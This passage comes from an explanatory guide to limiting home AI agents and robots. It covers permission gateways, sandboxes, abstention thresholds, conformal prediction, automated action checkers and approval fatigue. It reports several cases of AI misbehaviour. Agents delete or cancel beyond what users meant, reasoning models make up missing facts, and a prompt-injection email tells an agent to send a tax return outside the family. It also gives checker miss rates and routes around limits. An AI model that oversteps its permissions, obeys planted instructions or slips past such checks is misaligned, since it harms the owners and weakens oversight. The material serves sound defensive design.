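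DJI's practical problems do apply to other machines. A hard limit works only if its map is accurate, and maps go out of date at different speeds. A garden may change once a year, while a fire zone can appear within an hour. A machine that depends on changing zones should check the age of its map before starting, and stay parked if it cannot get a recent one. A mower with a fixed garden map only needs to prompt its owner occasionally to confirm that nothing has moved.

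Exceptions are easier to handle for a mower than for a drone, because a mower's boundary usually encloses the owner's land. The owner can move the boundary without asking the maker, so the maker has no requests to review. For shared limits, such as airspace, the maker could verify fire services in advance and give them standing permission. This would not cover every volunteer who arrives at a disaster, but it would prevent the worst delays and keep the limits that protect everyone else.

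### The same idea in software

The owner or maker can limit what a software agent can reach, even though it has no physical position. The strongest measure is to give it a separate computer with none of the family's files on it. A separate user account on a shared computer is cheaper and lets the operating system block access to everyone else's folders, but it protects less because a flaw in the operating system can expose the other accounts.

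A sandbox lets the owner choose which folders the agent's programs can access and whether those programs can use the internet. Giving them access to the whole home folder defeats the purpose, because that folder often contains saved passwords.

The agent's credentials determine what it can do on other companies' servers. A password usually gives full control of an account, while an access token can carry narrower rights, such as reading a calendar without changing it. The owner can also cancel a token without changing the password. However, the available rights do not always match what an owner wants. Some email services, for example, combine the right to write drafts with the right to send them.

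Lists of allowed sites and recipients limit where information can go. They are safer than lists of blocked sites because nobody can name every harmful site in advance. Information can still leak through an allowed site that lets visitors post comments or upload files, because the agent can use those features to publish whatever it has read.

Spending caps work best when the bank or the model's provider enforces them, for example through a prepaid card. An agent can still exceed a cap before the provider records its spending. If the provider updates its bill once an hour and the agent can spend €6 an hour, it can exceed the cap by €6, so the cap should be at least €6 below what the owner can afford to lose. A prepaid balance avoids this if the provider checks it before each request.

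### Why written instructions are weaker

A language model chooses each action from the text in its context. An instruction such as "never delete anything" is part of that text, along with the owner's other requests and every email the agent has read. The model usually follows the instruction, but it may misjudge whether the instruction applies, or follow an attacker's message instead. The software may also drop the instruction from the context, as happened with Yue's inbox.

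Small failure rates add up during unattended work. If a model fails to follow an instruction in one of every 10,000 actions on average, an agent that takes 2,880 actions a night has about a 25% chance of breaking the instruction on any given night and about an 87% chance over a week.

With an external limit, the model can only request an action, and an ordinary program checks the request against a fixed rule to decide whether to carry it out. The program does not interpret the emails the model reads, so a misleading email cannot change its decision. If the agent's token carries no right to delete, the mail server refuses every deletion, even if the model has read a misleading email or lost an earlier instruction.

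External limits fail in other ways. The agent may be able to edit the file that contains its rules, or find another route to the same result. An agent whose token doesn't allow it to delete email could still delete it through a browser that is already logged in to the mailbox. Whoever sets up the agent has to look for such routes, since one is enough to bypass the limit. Written instructions remain useful for matters of judgment where a mistake would do little harm, such as which newsletters the family likes to keep.

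### A permission list for the family's email agent

The household's agent sorts email overnight and can currently send and delete messages. A safer design puts a gateway between the agent and the mailbox. The gateway is a small program that holds the access token and offers the agent only certain functions. The numbers below are starting points that the family can adjust.

| Action | Permission | How the limit works |
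|---|---|---|
| Read messages | Yes, except login codes, password resets and bank messages | The gateway filters them out |
| Label and archive | Up to 300 messages a night | The gateway counts them |
| Delete | No, but the agent can move messages to a "To delete" folder | The gateway has no delete function |
| Write drafts | Yes | The gateway saves them unsent |
| Send | Up to ten messages a night, to five family addresses | The gateway checks the full address and the count |
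| Open attachments | Only inside the sandbox | The sandbox has no access to family files |
| Open links | No | The sandbox blocks websites |
| Change forwarding, filters or passwords | No | The gateway has no such function |
| Spend money | €2 a night for running the model | The provider checks a prepaid balance, and the agent has no card |
| Change this list | No | The list sits in a parent's account |

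Even read-only access to email is risky, because many websites reset forgotten passwords by email. Anyone who controls an agent that can read those messages may be able to take over the family's other accounts. The filter will miss some reset emails, so important accounts should also require a code from an app or a physical key. Forwarding is a separate risk because a forwarding rule would keep sending copies of the family's email to an outsider long after somebody had switched the agent off.

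Suppose an email arrives at 2 a.m. with hidden text telling the agent to send last year's tax return to an outside address. The model may try to do it, but the gateway blocks the email because the address is not on the list. The agent cannot put the information in a web link either, because the sandbox blocks websites. It can still leave a draft addressed to the attacker, which a parent might send the next morning without looking closely. The gateway should therefore clearly mark drafts to new addresses.

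The list delays some routine tasks. When the dentist asks the family to confirm an appointment, the reply waits as a draft until morning. The list also cannot prevent bad decisions within the agent's permissions, such as archiving a notice that school closes early. Some products add a classifier that judges individual actions, but it can mistakenly allow an action that a missing permission would have blocked.

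Few households could write a gateway, so the maker has to supply it. If the product has none, the family can create a separate mailbox for the agent and automatically forward copies of ordinary mail to it, leaving out anything from the bank. The agent can then delete any message there without affecting the original, though it cannot tidy the real inbox this way. It may still be able to write to strangers from its own address, so the family should also withhold permission to send if the product allows that.

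## When the system should decline to act

A permission list defines what an agent can do, but the agent still has to decide whether to take a permitted action when it is in doubt. The family's gateway lets it archive 300 messages a night, and one of them may be a school notice that looks like advertising. A maker can compare the harm of a mistake with the harm of declining, and so work out how sure the agent needs to be before it acts.

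### The cost of a mistake and the cost of asking

The comparison is known as Chow's rule. It dates from 1970 and was meant for programs that sort items into categories and can reject an item they are unsure about. Applied to an agent, it means acting only if:

chance of error × cost of error < cost of declining or asking

Dividing the cost of asking by the cost of an error gives the highest acceptable chance of error. The costs below are only illustrative.

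| Action | Cost of an error | Cost of asking | Act if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete a message | $50 | $0.50 | 1% |
| Archive a message | $1 | $0.50 | 50% |

An agent that is 90% sure a message is junk should archive it without asking, but should ask before deleting it. A single confidence threshold for every action would be too strict for archiving or too lax for deletion. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the cost of an error at 1 and lets the cost of rejection (declining to answer), c, vary from case to case. The program answers only if the probability of its best answer is above 1 − c. If asking the owner costs 0.50 and a wrong deletion costs 50, c is 0.50 ÷ 50, or 0.01, so the agent must be more than 99% sure before deleting the message.

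The estimates can be rough. If a wrong deletion costs $25 or $100 instead of $50, the limit moves to 2% or 0.5%, and either way an agent that is 90% sure should still ask. But the estimated cost of an error has to include harm to other people, such as a customer whose address the agent sends to the wrong person.

The agent often has a better option than acting or asking. Suppose it is about to delete 200 messages in one night, and each deletion has a 2% chance of being a mistake. Deleting them all has an expected cost of $200, and asking about them all costs $100. Moving them to a "To delete" folder, where a mistake might cost $1, has an expected cost of $4.

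The rule can give absurd results if it leaves out safe options such as waiting. Suppose that waking a parent at 3 a.m. to ask about deleting a message would cost $20 in lost sleep and goodwill. If the agent uses that figure as the cost of asking, it may delete the message even when the chance of a mistake is as high as 40%. It should compare deletion with the lowest-cost safe alternative, which at 3 a.m. is to leave the message alone until morning.

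### When the agent is less reliable than its confidence suggests

The rule depends on calibration, which means that a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated agent is 90% confident in each of 100 actions, about 90 of them will be correct.

Suppose an agent is 99.5% confident in each of 1,000 message deletions. If it is well calibrated, it will make about five mistakes, costing $250. Asking about every message would cost $500, so the agent is right to go ahead. But if it is correct only 95% of the time, it will make about 50 mistakes, costing $2,500, which is five times the cost of asking, even though it followed the rule exactly.

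*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are only estimates from data, as an agent's normally are. This problem is slightly reduced because the agent only needs to know which side of the threshold it is on. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rejection cost is 0.2, so the program should answer if its probability of being right is above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

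A maker can therefore focus on checking calibration near the thresholds. This is easy for archiving, where the threshold is 50%. For permanent deletion, the maker would need about 300 deletions without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Those deletions also have to resemble the ones the agent will make in the owner's inbox.

### Robots that ask when more than one action is plausible

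A method called conformal prediction can work with badly calibrated scores. It uses examples with known answers to find out how low the score of a correct answer tends to fall, then keeps every option that scores at least that high. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, an early planner for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

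1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model gives each option a score for how likely it is to be the right one.
3. Before the robot goes into use, people label the right option in a set of example situations. The software records the score that the model gave to each right option.
4. The software sets a cut-off that enough of those right options would have passed.
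5. In a new situation, it keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose that in nine example situations the right option scored 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15, and the maker wants the right option to be kept at least 80% of the time. The method adds one to the number of examples and takes 80% of the result, which is eight. The cut-off is therefore the eighth-highest score, 0.40. If the plastic bowl now scores 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.45, both remain and the robot asks. If they score 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead with it.

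KnowNo used 400 examples. In tasks with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so KnowNo treated the whole sequence as one example and used the lowest score in it.

The method guarantees that the robot will succeed at least as often as the maker specified, provided that new situations come from the same source as the examples. There is a 1% chance that the guarantee fails because the examples happened to be unrepresentative. The model's scores don't have to be accurate, because with poor scores the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the planner still met its target but needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

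The guarantee also assumes that the robot perceives the objects correctly, can carry out its plan, and gets correct answers from people. In the kitchen trials the target was 85%. The robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

KnowNo reduced requests for help by 10% to 24% compared with simpler methods, but in a food-sorting test it still needed help at least once in 92% of trials, which is too often for a robot working overnight.

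The success rate also covers all tasks, including those where a person helped. If a robot with an 85% target asks for help with 67 of 100 tasks, up to 15 can still fail, and all 15 could be among the 33 it does alone, which would be a 45% failure rate on those tasks. A stricter target helps but needs more examples. By KnowNo's formula, 400 examples can guarantee a success rate of at most about 98.9%, so the 99% needed for permanent deletion would take about 460.

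### Why a new garden or inbox breaks the guarantee

A maker will probably collect its examples from test gardens and its employees' inboxes. The smallholder's inbox contains wine orders in two languages, and the household's lawn has a trampoline that moves every week. If the model gives the right option lower scores in such cases than it did in the examples, the cut-off is too high. The system may then discard the right option, keep a single wrong one, and act when it should ask. The system does not signal that the guarantee no longer holds. A scammer can cause the same problem deliberately by writing an email unlike anything in the examples.

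Ren and colleagues imagined that a robot would collect examples from its owner at home. Labelling 400 examples took the researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. Few families would do that once, let alone every time their circumstances changed.

An email agent can spend its first few weeks only making suggestions, while the owner checks a random selection of messages, including some the agent was sure about. This is better than learning from the owner's corrections, which are a biased sample because the owner corrects only the mistakes they notice. The checks give relatively few labels, but these come from the owner's own inbox.

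### How often current models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the standard test of whether models decline to answer, combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, leave out essential information, or concern events after the model's training. For example, a user states a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give their dog, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight or explain that it is missing.

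The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of that training. The reasoning models often made up the missing information. Some produced reasoning that contained doubts, followed by a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that a reasoning model's internal states can indicate that a problem has no solution even when its answer doesn't. A maker may therefore be able to find warning signs in a model's reasoning or internal states when the final answer shows none.

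Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt (the maker's standing instructions to the model) made models abstain more often without many more needless refusals, but they doubted that this fixed the underlying problem. They used another model to judge the responses, and its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now several generations old.

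More recent figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and questions it declined. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of all answers are wrong. The figures below for GPT-6.2 Astra come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for the other models come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last column is calculated from the firm's published scores.

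| Model | Guesses when it lacks the correct answer | Wrong answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | About 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | About 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | About 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | – |

Models differ enough to affect which one a maker should choose for unattended work. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for Carbon and about 65% for Opus, but it rarely gave a wrong answer. For an agent working overnight, Argon's caution may matter more than the extra correct answers.

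Newer models sometimes guess more than the ones they replace. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% to 51% between one leading OpenAI model and the next, GPT-6 Astra. The rate then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Carbon also guesses more than the earlier Argon. An agent that used to leave doubtful messages alone may start acting on them when an update replaces its model, so the maker has to retest abstention with each new model.

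Both tests consist of questions, and an agent that knows when it lacks a fact may still misjudge when to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests that judgment more directly, with agents that use tools and can cause real side effects. It covers decisions to stop before a task begins and partway through. Stopping partway matters a great deal in unattended work, where an agent may start with a clear request to pay a bill and only later find two invoices with different amounts. The benchmark uses a paired design because an agent can fail by acting too readily or by stopping too readily, and a test that rewarded only stopping would give a perfect score to an agent that never did anything.

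AgentAbstain also describes an earlier test, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents made up missing information instead of asking for it. It also cites Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, who argue that measuring agents only by how many tasks they complete trains them to comply when they should stop. They propose a checkpoint before each tool call that blocks the action if the request is unclear, a fact needs checking, or the agent lacks authority. The checkpoint then asks the user, makes a limited check, or hands the task over. For the two invoices, the limited check might be to look up the original order.

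Some evidence suggests that an agent in everyday use stops when work gets harder. Anthropic studied 500,000 sessions with Claude Code and found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, which may partly explain the result.

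Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Many of the stops had little to do with risk. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval in 11%. A programmer was present in these sessions, so they are weak evidence about what an agent does at night when nobody answers.

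### Rules that need no confidence estimate

An agent's confidence is hard to trust, so makers should use fixed rules wherever a simple measurement can identify a dangerous situation. A robot mower that never runs after sunset doesn't have to estimate the chance that a dark shape is a hedgehog. Fixed rules are crude, but owners can understand them and check that they work.

| Condition | Rule | What it still misses |
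|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Park the mower from sunset to sunrise | Children and animals that are outside by day |
| Wind | Don't spray above the wind limit on the chemical's label, or in nearly still air | Gusts between readings |
| Blocked sensor | Don't move if a safety sensor sends no data or fails its self-test | A smeared lens that still sends a picture |
| Unknown recipient | Save a draft instead of sending | A known contact whose account has been hijacked |
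| Vague instruction | Don't delete, pay or cancel unless the owner has identified the item | An owner who identifies the wrong one |

The wind rule needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because on calm evenings a layer of cool air near the ground can hold fine droplets together and carry them onto a neighbour's land. The rule also needs a gap between the wind speeds at which the machine stops and restarts. If the vineyard machine stops at 4 metres per second and restarts at 3.9, it will keep switching on and off when the wind hovers around 4. It could wait to restart until the wind has stayed below 3 metres per second for ten minutes.

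Each sensor should regularly signal that it is working, and the mower should stop when those signals stop. The usual mistake is to let the mower move whenever no obstacle has been reported, because the software then can't distinguish a dead sensor from an empty lawn. To detect a smeared lens, the mower can check at the start of each run that its camera can see a marker on the charging station.

Vague instructions are the hardest to write a rule for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project's code). The agent searched for matching branches on a shared server and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.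 A household agent could similarly cancel the wrong order if a parent told it to "cancel the delivery" when two were on the way.

The automated checker in Claude Code blocks both actions because the user had not clearly authorised them. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, and it treats a remark such as "can we fix this?" as a question, not a command. It also blocks the agent from sending data to a service the user never specified.

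A model has to interpret these written rules, and it makes mistakes. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the model let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. The sample is small, but it suggests that an ordinary program should do the checking where it can. A program can't judge whether "the delivery" is vague, but it can refuse to cancel an order until the owner has selected its order number.

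### When the system declines too often

Unnecessary refusals inconvenience the owner, who will soon loosen the safe configuration of a system that keeps refusing. Anthropic's checker shows that reducing these refusals can mean missing more dangerous actions. Its fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first one flags. With both stages, the checker blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones.

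At those rates, if an agent took 2,880 harmless actions in a night, the first stage alone would block about 245 of them, and both stages together would block about 12. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. If the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks a person, or shuts down if it has no way to ask. With one action every ten seconds, the first stage alone would reach 20 mistaken blocks in about 40 minutes. With both stages, that would take about 14 hours, so the agent could finish its eight-hour night first.

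Anthropic therefore accepted more missed dangers to keep the agent running. That is reasonable for a programmer whose files have version control, but less so for a family without backups. A maker can reduce this trade-off by applying the strict first stage only to irreversible actions. At the rate in Anthropic's sample of agents, an agent would attempt about 23 of these a night, and the first stage would wrongly block about two, which the owner can deal with in the morning.

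### When doing nothing causes the harm

So far, declining has meant a delay or a small nuisance. If plants or animals depend on the system, doing nothing can be the more expensive mistake. The comparison then has to include both errors, and the system should act if:

chance that acting is wrong × cost of acting wrongly < chance that acting is right × cost of wrongly doing nothing

Suppose the smallholder raises young vines in a greenhouse with automatic watering. It has been hot for three days, but the moisture sensor reports wet soil. An unnecessary watering costs $5, while missing a necessary one costs $200 in dead plants. The system should water unless the probability that the soil is wet enough is above about 98%. On a cool day, when missing a necessary watering costs perhaps $1, it should skip the watering if that probability is above about 17%.

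When a greenhouse watering system does nothing, the harm grows with time, so a system that can safely decline to act one day may not be able to the next. If the sensor fails, the system should fall back to a small fixed amount of water each morning. It also needs a limit on total volume so that a stuck valve cannot flood the greenhouse.

The mower is safest when it stays parked at dusk, but a henhouse door that stays open at dusk lets in foxes. The door should close at a fixed time after sunset if its light sensor is dirty. This may shut out a hen that is late to roost, but leaving the door open puts the whole flock at risk.

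Acting isn't always the safer choice in animal care. A feeder that isn't sure whether it has fed the cat can usually give another small meal. But a double dose of insulin can kill a diabetic cat within hours, while a single missed dose rarely does, so a system that can't tell whether the cat has had its insulin should withhold the dose and alert someone. Several missed doses are also dangerous, so an owner should leave the system unattended only if someone can reach the cat within the day.

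## When to ask the owner, and what to do without an answer

An agent that declines to act can pass the decision to its owner. This helps only if the owner reads the request, and approval fatigue makes that less likely.

### What asking achieves

The best evidence comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026 to support its new default for Claude Code. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

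The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same ones. The company also reported how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The checker missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Asking a person to approve every action as well as running the checker would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

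Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Approval fatigue is still the most likely explanation for such a large drop.

A household's rate could be higher or lower. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so a parent might look harder at a request to delete the family photographs. But the testers were professionals, and many parents would not recognise a dangerous command even if they read it carefully.

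Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the checker.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical. Anthropic was also studying its own product, with its own model as the judge. Still, the result agrees with the experiment, and the gap appeared at every level of severity.

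Prompts can't protect people who have turned them off. Since 25% of Claude Code sessions started without prompts, asking would catch about 10% of dangerous commands (75% of 13.6%), assuming dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions.

Reports of damage show the same two problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide, usually because it showed a technical command instead of its effect on the files.

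### Single requests and whole plans

People are much more critical of an agent's plans than of its requests to take a single action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its single-action permission requests.

Users rejected 39% of plans and approved 97% of single requests, but these rates aren't directly comparable. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while most single requests are harmless and deserve approval. The rejections show that users read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but not that they catch 39% of dangerous plans. The approval rate for single requests doesn't show whether users read those requests closely.

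A plan is also easier to judge than a single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. For example, a request to copy a file to a shared folder looks harmless unless the owner knows that the agent will then email everyone a link to that folder, and a plan would show both steps together.

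An agent should ask its owner about goals, limits and irreversible steps, and leave routine actions to fixed limits and an automated checker. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends showing a plan before any consequential work begins, then asking again only when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's normal scope.

Products don't always move in this direction. In Anthropic's older browser panel, Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will visit and the approach it will take, and the owner approves the plan once. The newer panel has dropped this step. An owner who chooses manual approval gets a request before each action, and people tend to approve such requests without much thought. In every mode, the agent still needs explicit permission to change its permission settings, authorise another service, or enter potentially sensitive information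 on a website.

### How an automated checker works

Claude Code's checker, a second AI model, skips routine actions such as reading a file. For other actions, it receives what the user has written, the agent's past actions and the action the agent now proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the checker to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

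Because of this isolation, if an agent tries to cancel order 4471 and the owner never mentioned that number, the checker can't determine whether the agent found it in a confirmation email or made it up. By contrast, the reviewing model for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also receives relevant results from the agent's tools and can look up missing facts, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives it more context but also exposes it to more text that somebody else may have written.

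Anthropic's checker works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

The default settings include more than twenty rules on what to block. Anthropic wrote them for programmers, but most have an equivalent at home:

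| Group of rules | Example for programmers | Household equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Mass deletion of cloud storage | Emptying the family's photo archive |
| Weakening security | Turning off logs | Turning off login alerts for the bank |
| Trusting outsiders | Sending data to a service the user never named | Uploading a passport scan to an unfamiliar site |
| Bypassing review or affecting others | Changing a shared system | Cancelling an appointment that another parent made |

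The checker also enforces limits that the user states in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review", it blocks the matching actions until they lift the limit, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. But Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* warns that such a limit can disappear from a long conversation, as Summer Yue's instruction did. For a firm guarantee, it recommends a separate rule that denies the action.

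### How often the checker is wrong

The checker's error rates from March 2026, 0.4% for false alarms and 17% for misses, come from agents used by Anthropic's own employees. In a separate test, the checker missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to an owner and the least certain. It represents about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

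*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the checker on deliberately ambiguous requests, a harder workload than everyday use, and found that it missed 81% of overreaching actions. An owner should therefore name the files, people or orders a task concerns, rather than rely on the checker to work out what a vague request covers.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, tested attacks from outside by running 72 scenarios ten times each, with hidden instructions meant to make the agent cause serious harm. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the checker on. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that the checker is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He also wants more independent confirmation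 of the attack results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The household's permission list is meant to restrict access in the same way.

OpenAI's reviewer performs similarly on the company's own tests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached. They caution that it does not guarantee security.

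In March, Anthropic said its checker was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action themselves. The August study suggests that few people do. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes, and an owner who gets two such requests a month can probably review them carefully.

Anthropic introduced the checker on 24 March 2026 as a preview for business teams and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code in August, and announced on 22 October that it would become the default in most Claude apps on personal and small-team plans the following week. According to a newer edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the default now covers interactive Claude Code sessions on all plans. It doesn't cover runs scheduled without a screen, so owners should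 check the setting for those themselves.

### An alert budget

Dangerous actions are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. A maker can estimate how many alarms to expect before deciding which ones should reach the owner.

Suppose a household's agent has 500 actions checked each day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes 0.5 dangerous actions a day and 499.5 harmless ones. At Anthropic's March rates:

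- False alarms: 499.5 × 0.4% = about 2.0 a day
- True alarms: 0.5 × 83% = about 0.4 a day
- Missed dangers: 0.5 × 17% = about 0.085 a day, or one every 12 days

About one alarm in six is therefore genuine. In general, if p is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are genuine = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured for household agents.

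| Dangerous actions | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Genuine share | One missed danger every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 4.2 | About two in three | 1.2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.4 | About one in six | 12 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.04 | About one in 49 | 118 days |

If one alarm in six is genuine, an owner has good reason to read each one, but if only one in 49 is, most owners would learn within a month to ignore them. An agent that rarely does anything dangerous is safer, but a larger share of its alarms are false, so the maker should show the owner fewer of them.

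Using only the strict first stage would produce about 42 false alarms a day in the middle case, and fewer than one alarm in 90 would be genuine, so it would be a poor way to decide when to message somebody's phone.

A blocked agent can often find a safer way to finish the task, so it doesn't need to ask the owner about every block. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

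If three in seven blocks lead to a question at home too, the 2.4 blocks a day in the middle case become about one question a day. With manual approval, the household would have had 500 questions a day. At one a day, the household would take seven weeks to reach the 50 prompts after which the testers blocked only 5%. But the study measured fatigue within a single session, so it can't show whether questions spread over weeks have the same effect.

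### Asking before the work starts

It is easiest to ask while the owner is still there. Before an overnight run, the household's agent can look through the inbox without changing anything, draw up a plan, and put all its questions on one screen at nine in the evening. The plan might be to archive 140 newsletters, move 22 old notices to the "To delete" folder and draft three replies. The agent might ask which of two invoices from the plumber is correct and whether a message from the school needs an answer tonight.

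In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) advises software engineers to agree on a kind of contract before each run, covering the goal, scope, exclusions, allowed tools, when to stop, what evidence will prove success, whom to contact, and how much time and money the agent may use. No family will write all this every night, but the maker can fill in most of it from the settings. The maker can also show only what differs from the previous run, since an identical screen every evening would soon become another prompt that people approve without reading.

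Asking early has limits, because the agent can't foresee an email that arrives at midnight and may be wrong about what it will find. It should treat the approval as covering only what the plan described. If it planned to archive 140 newsletters and finds 900, the other 760 need a new decision.

### Writing a request that the owner can judge

A request should say in ordinary words what the action will do and whether the owner can undo it. The study of file damage found that even a short command can hide everything the owner needs to know, because permission to run a script covers whatever the script contains.

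| Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|
| Allow the agent to use "send"? | Send your 2025 tax return to Anna Berg? You have never written to this address, and you can't take the message back. |
| Run the clean-up script? | Move 212 photographs to the bin? You can restore them for 30 days. |
| Approve payment? | Pay €340 to the plumber's new bank account? The bank may not be able to recover the money. |

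The software should determine the facts in an approval request, such as the address and the number of files, because the agent's own description of its action may be wrong. It should then carry out exactly the action it showed the owner. If the recipient or the amount changes after the owner approves, the approval no longer counts.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reviews research that found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate, and that the effect of a security warning depends strongly on its design. A request to send a tax return should therefore look different from a request to archive a newsletter.

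The answers an owner can choose from need as much thought as the question. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, recommends separating a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. A parent who declines to pay one invoice may want the agent to try again once the amount is right, or never to pay invoices at all, and a single "No" button doesn't distinguish the two. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a maker should not treat forty quick approvals as permission to stop asking.

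### Limiting questions and naming a second contact

A daily limit on questions makes the agent more selective about interrupting the owner. Three a day, apart from emergencies, is a reasonable starting point for a household. The agent should rank its questions by possible harm, because otherwise three trivial ones at breakfast could use up the limit before an important one at noon. Any further questions go into the evening list, and until evening the agent follows the rules for unanswered questions.

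An agent that keeps reaching the limit has badly chosen permissions. OpenAI likewise advises that if too many ordinary actions need automated review, users should first change the boundary rather than teach the reviewer to approve them. In the household, the owner might add the dentist to the approved recipients so that the agent no longer asks about every appointment.

In August 2026 Claude gained the ability to send messages from its users' Gmail accounts, and by default it asks for approval first, according to TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*. Some users worried that it would disclose confidential prices to clients, which could not be undone. The default is sensible for a family that sends three messages a day, but a smallholder who confirms forty wine orders in December would soon be approving them without checking them. She would do better to review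 the orders in one batch, with new customers and unusual amounts at the top.

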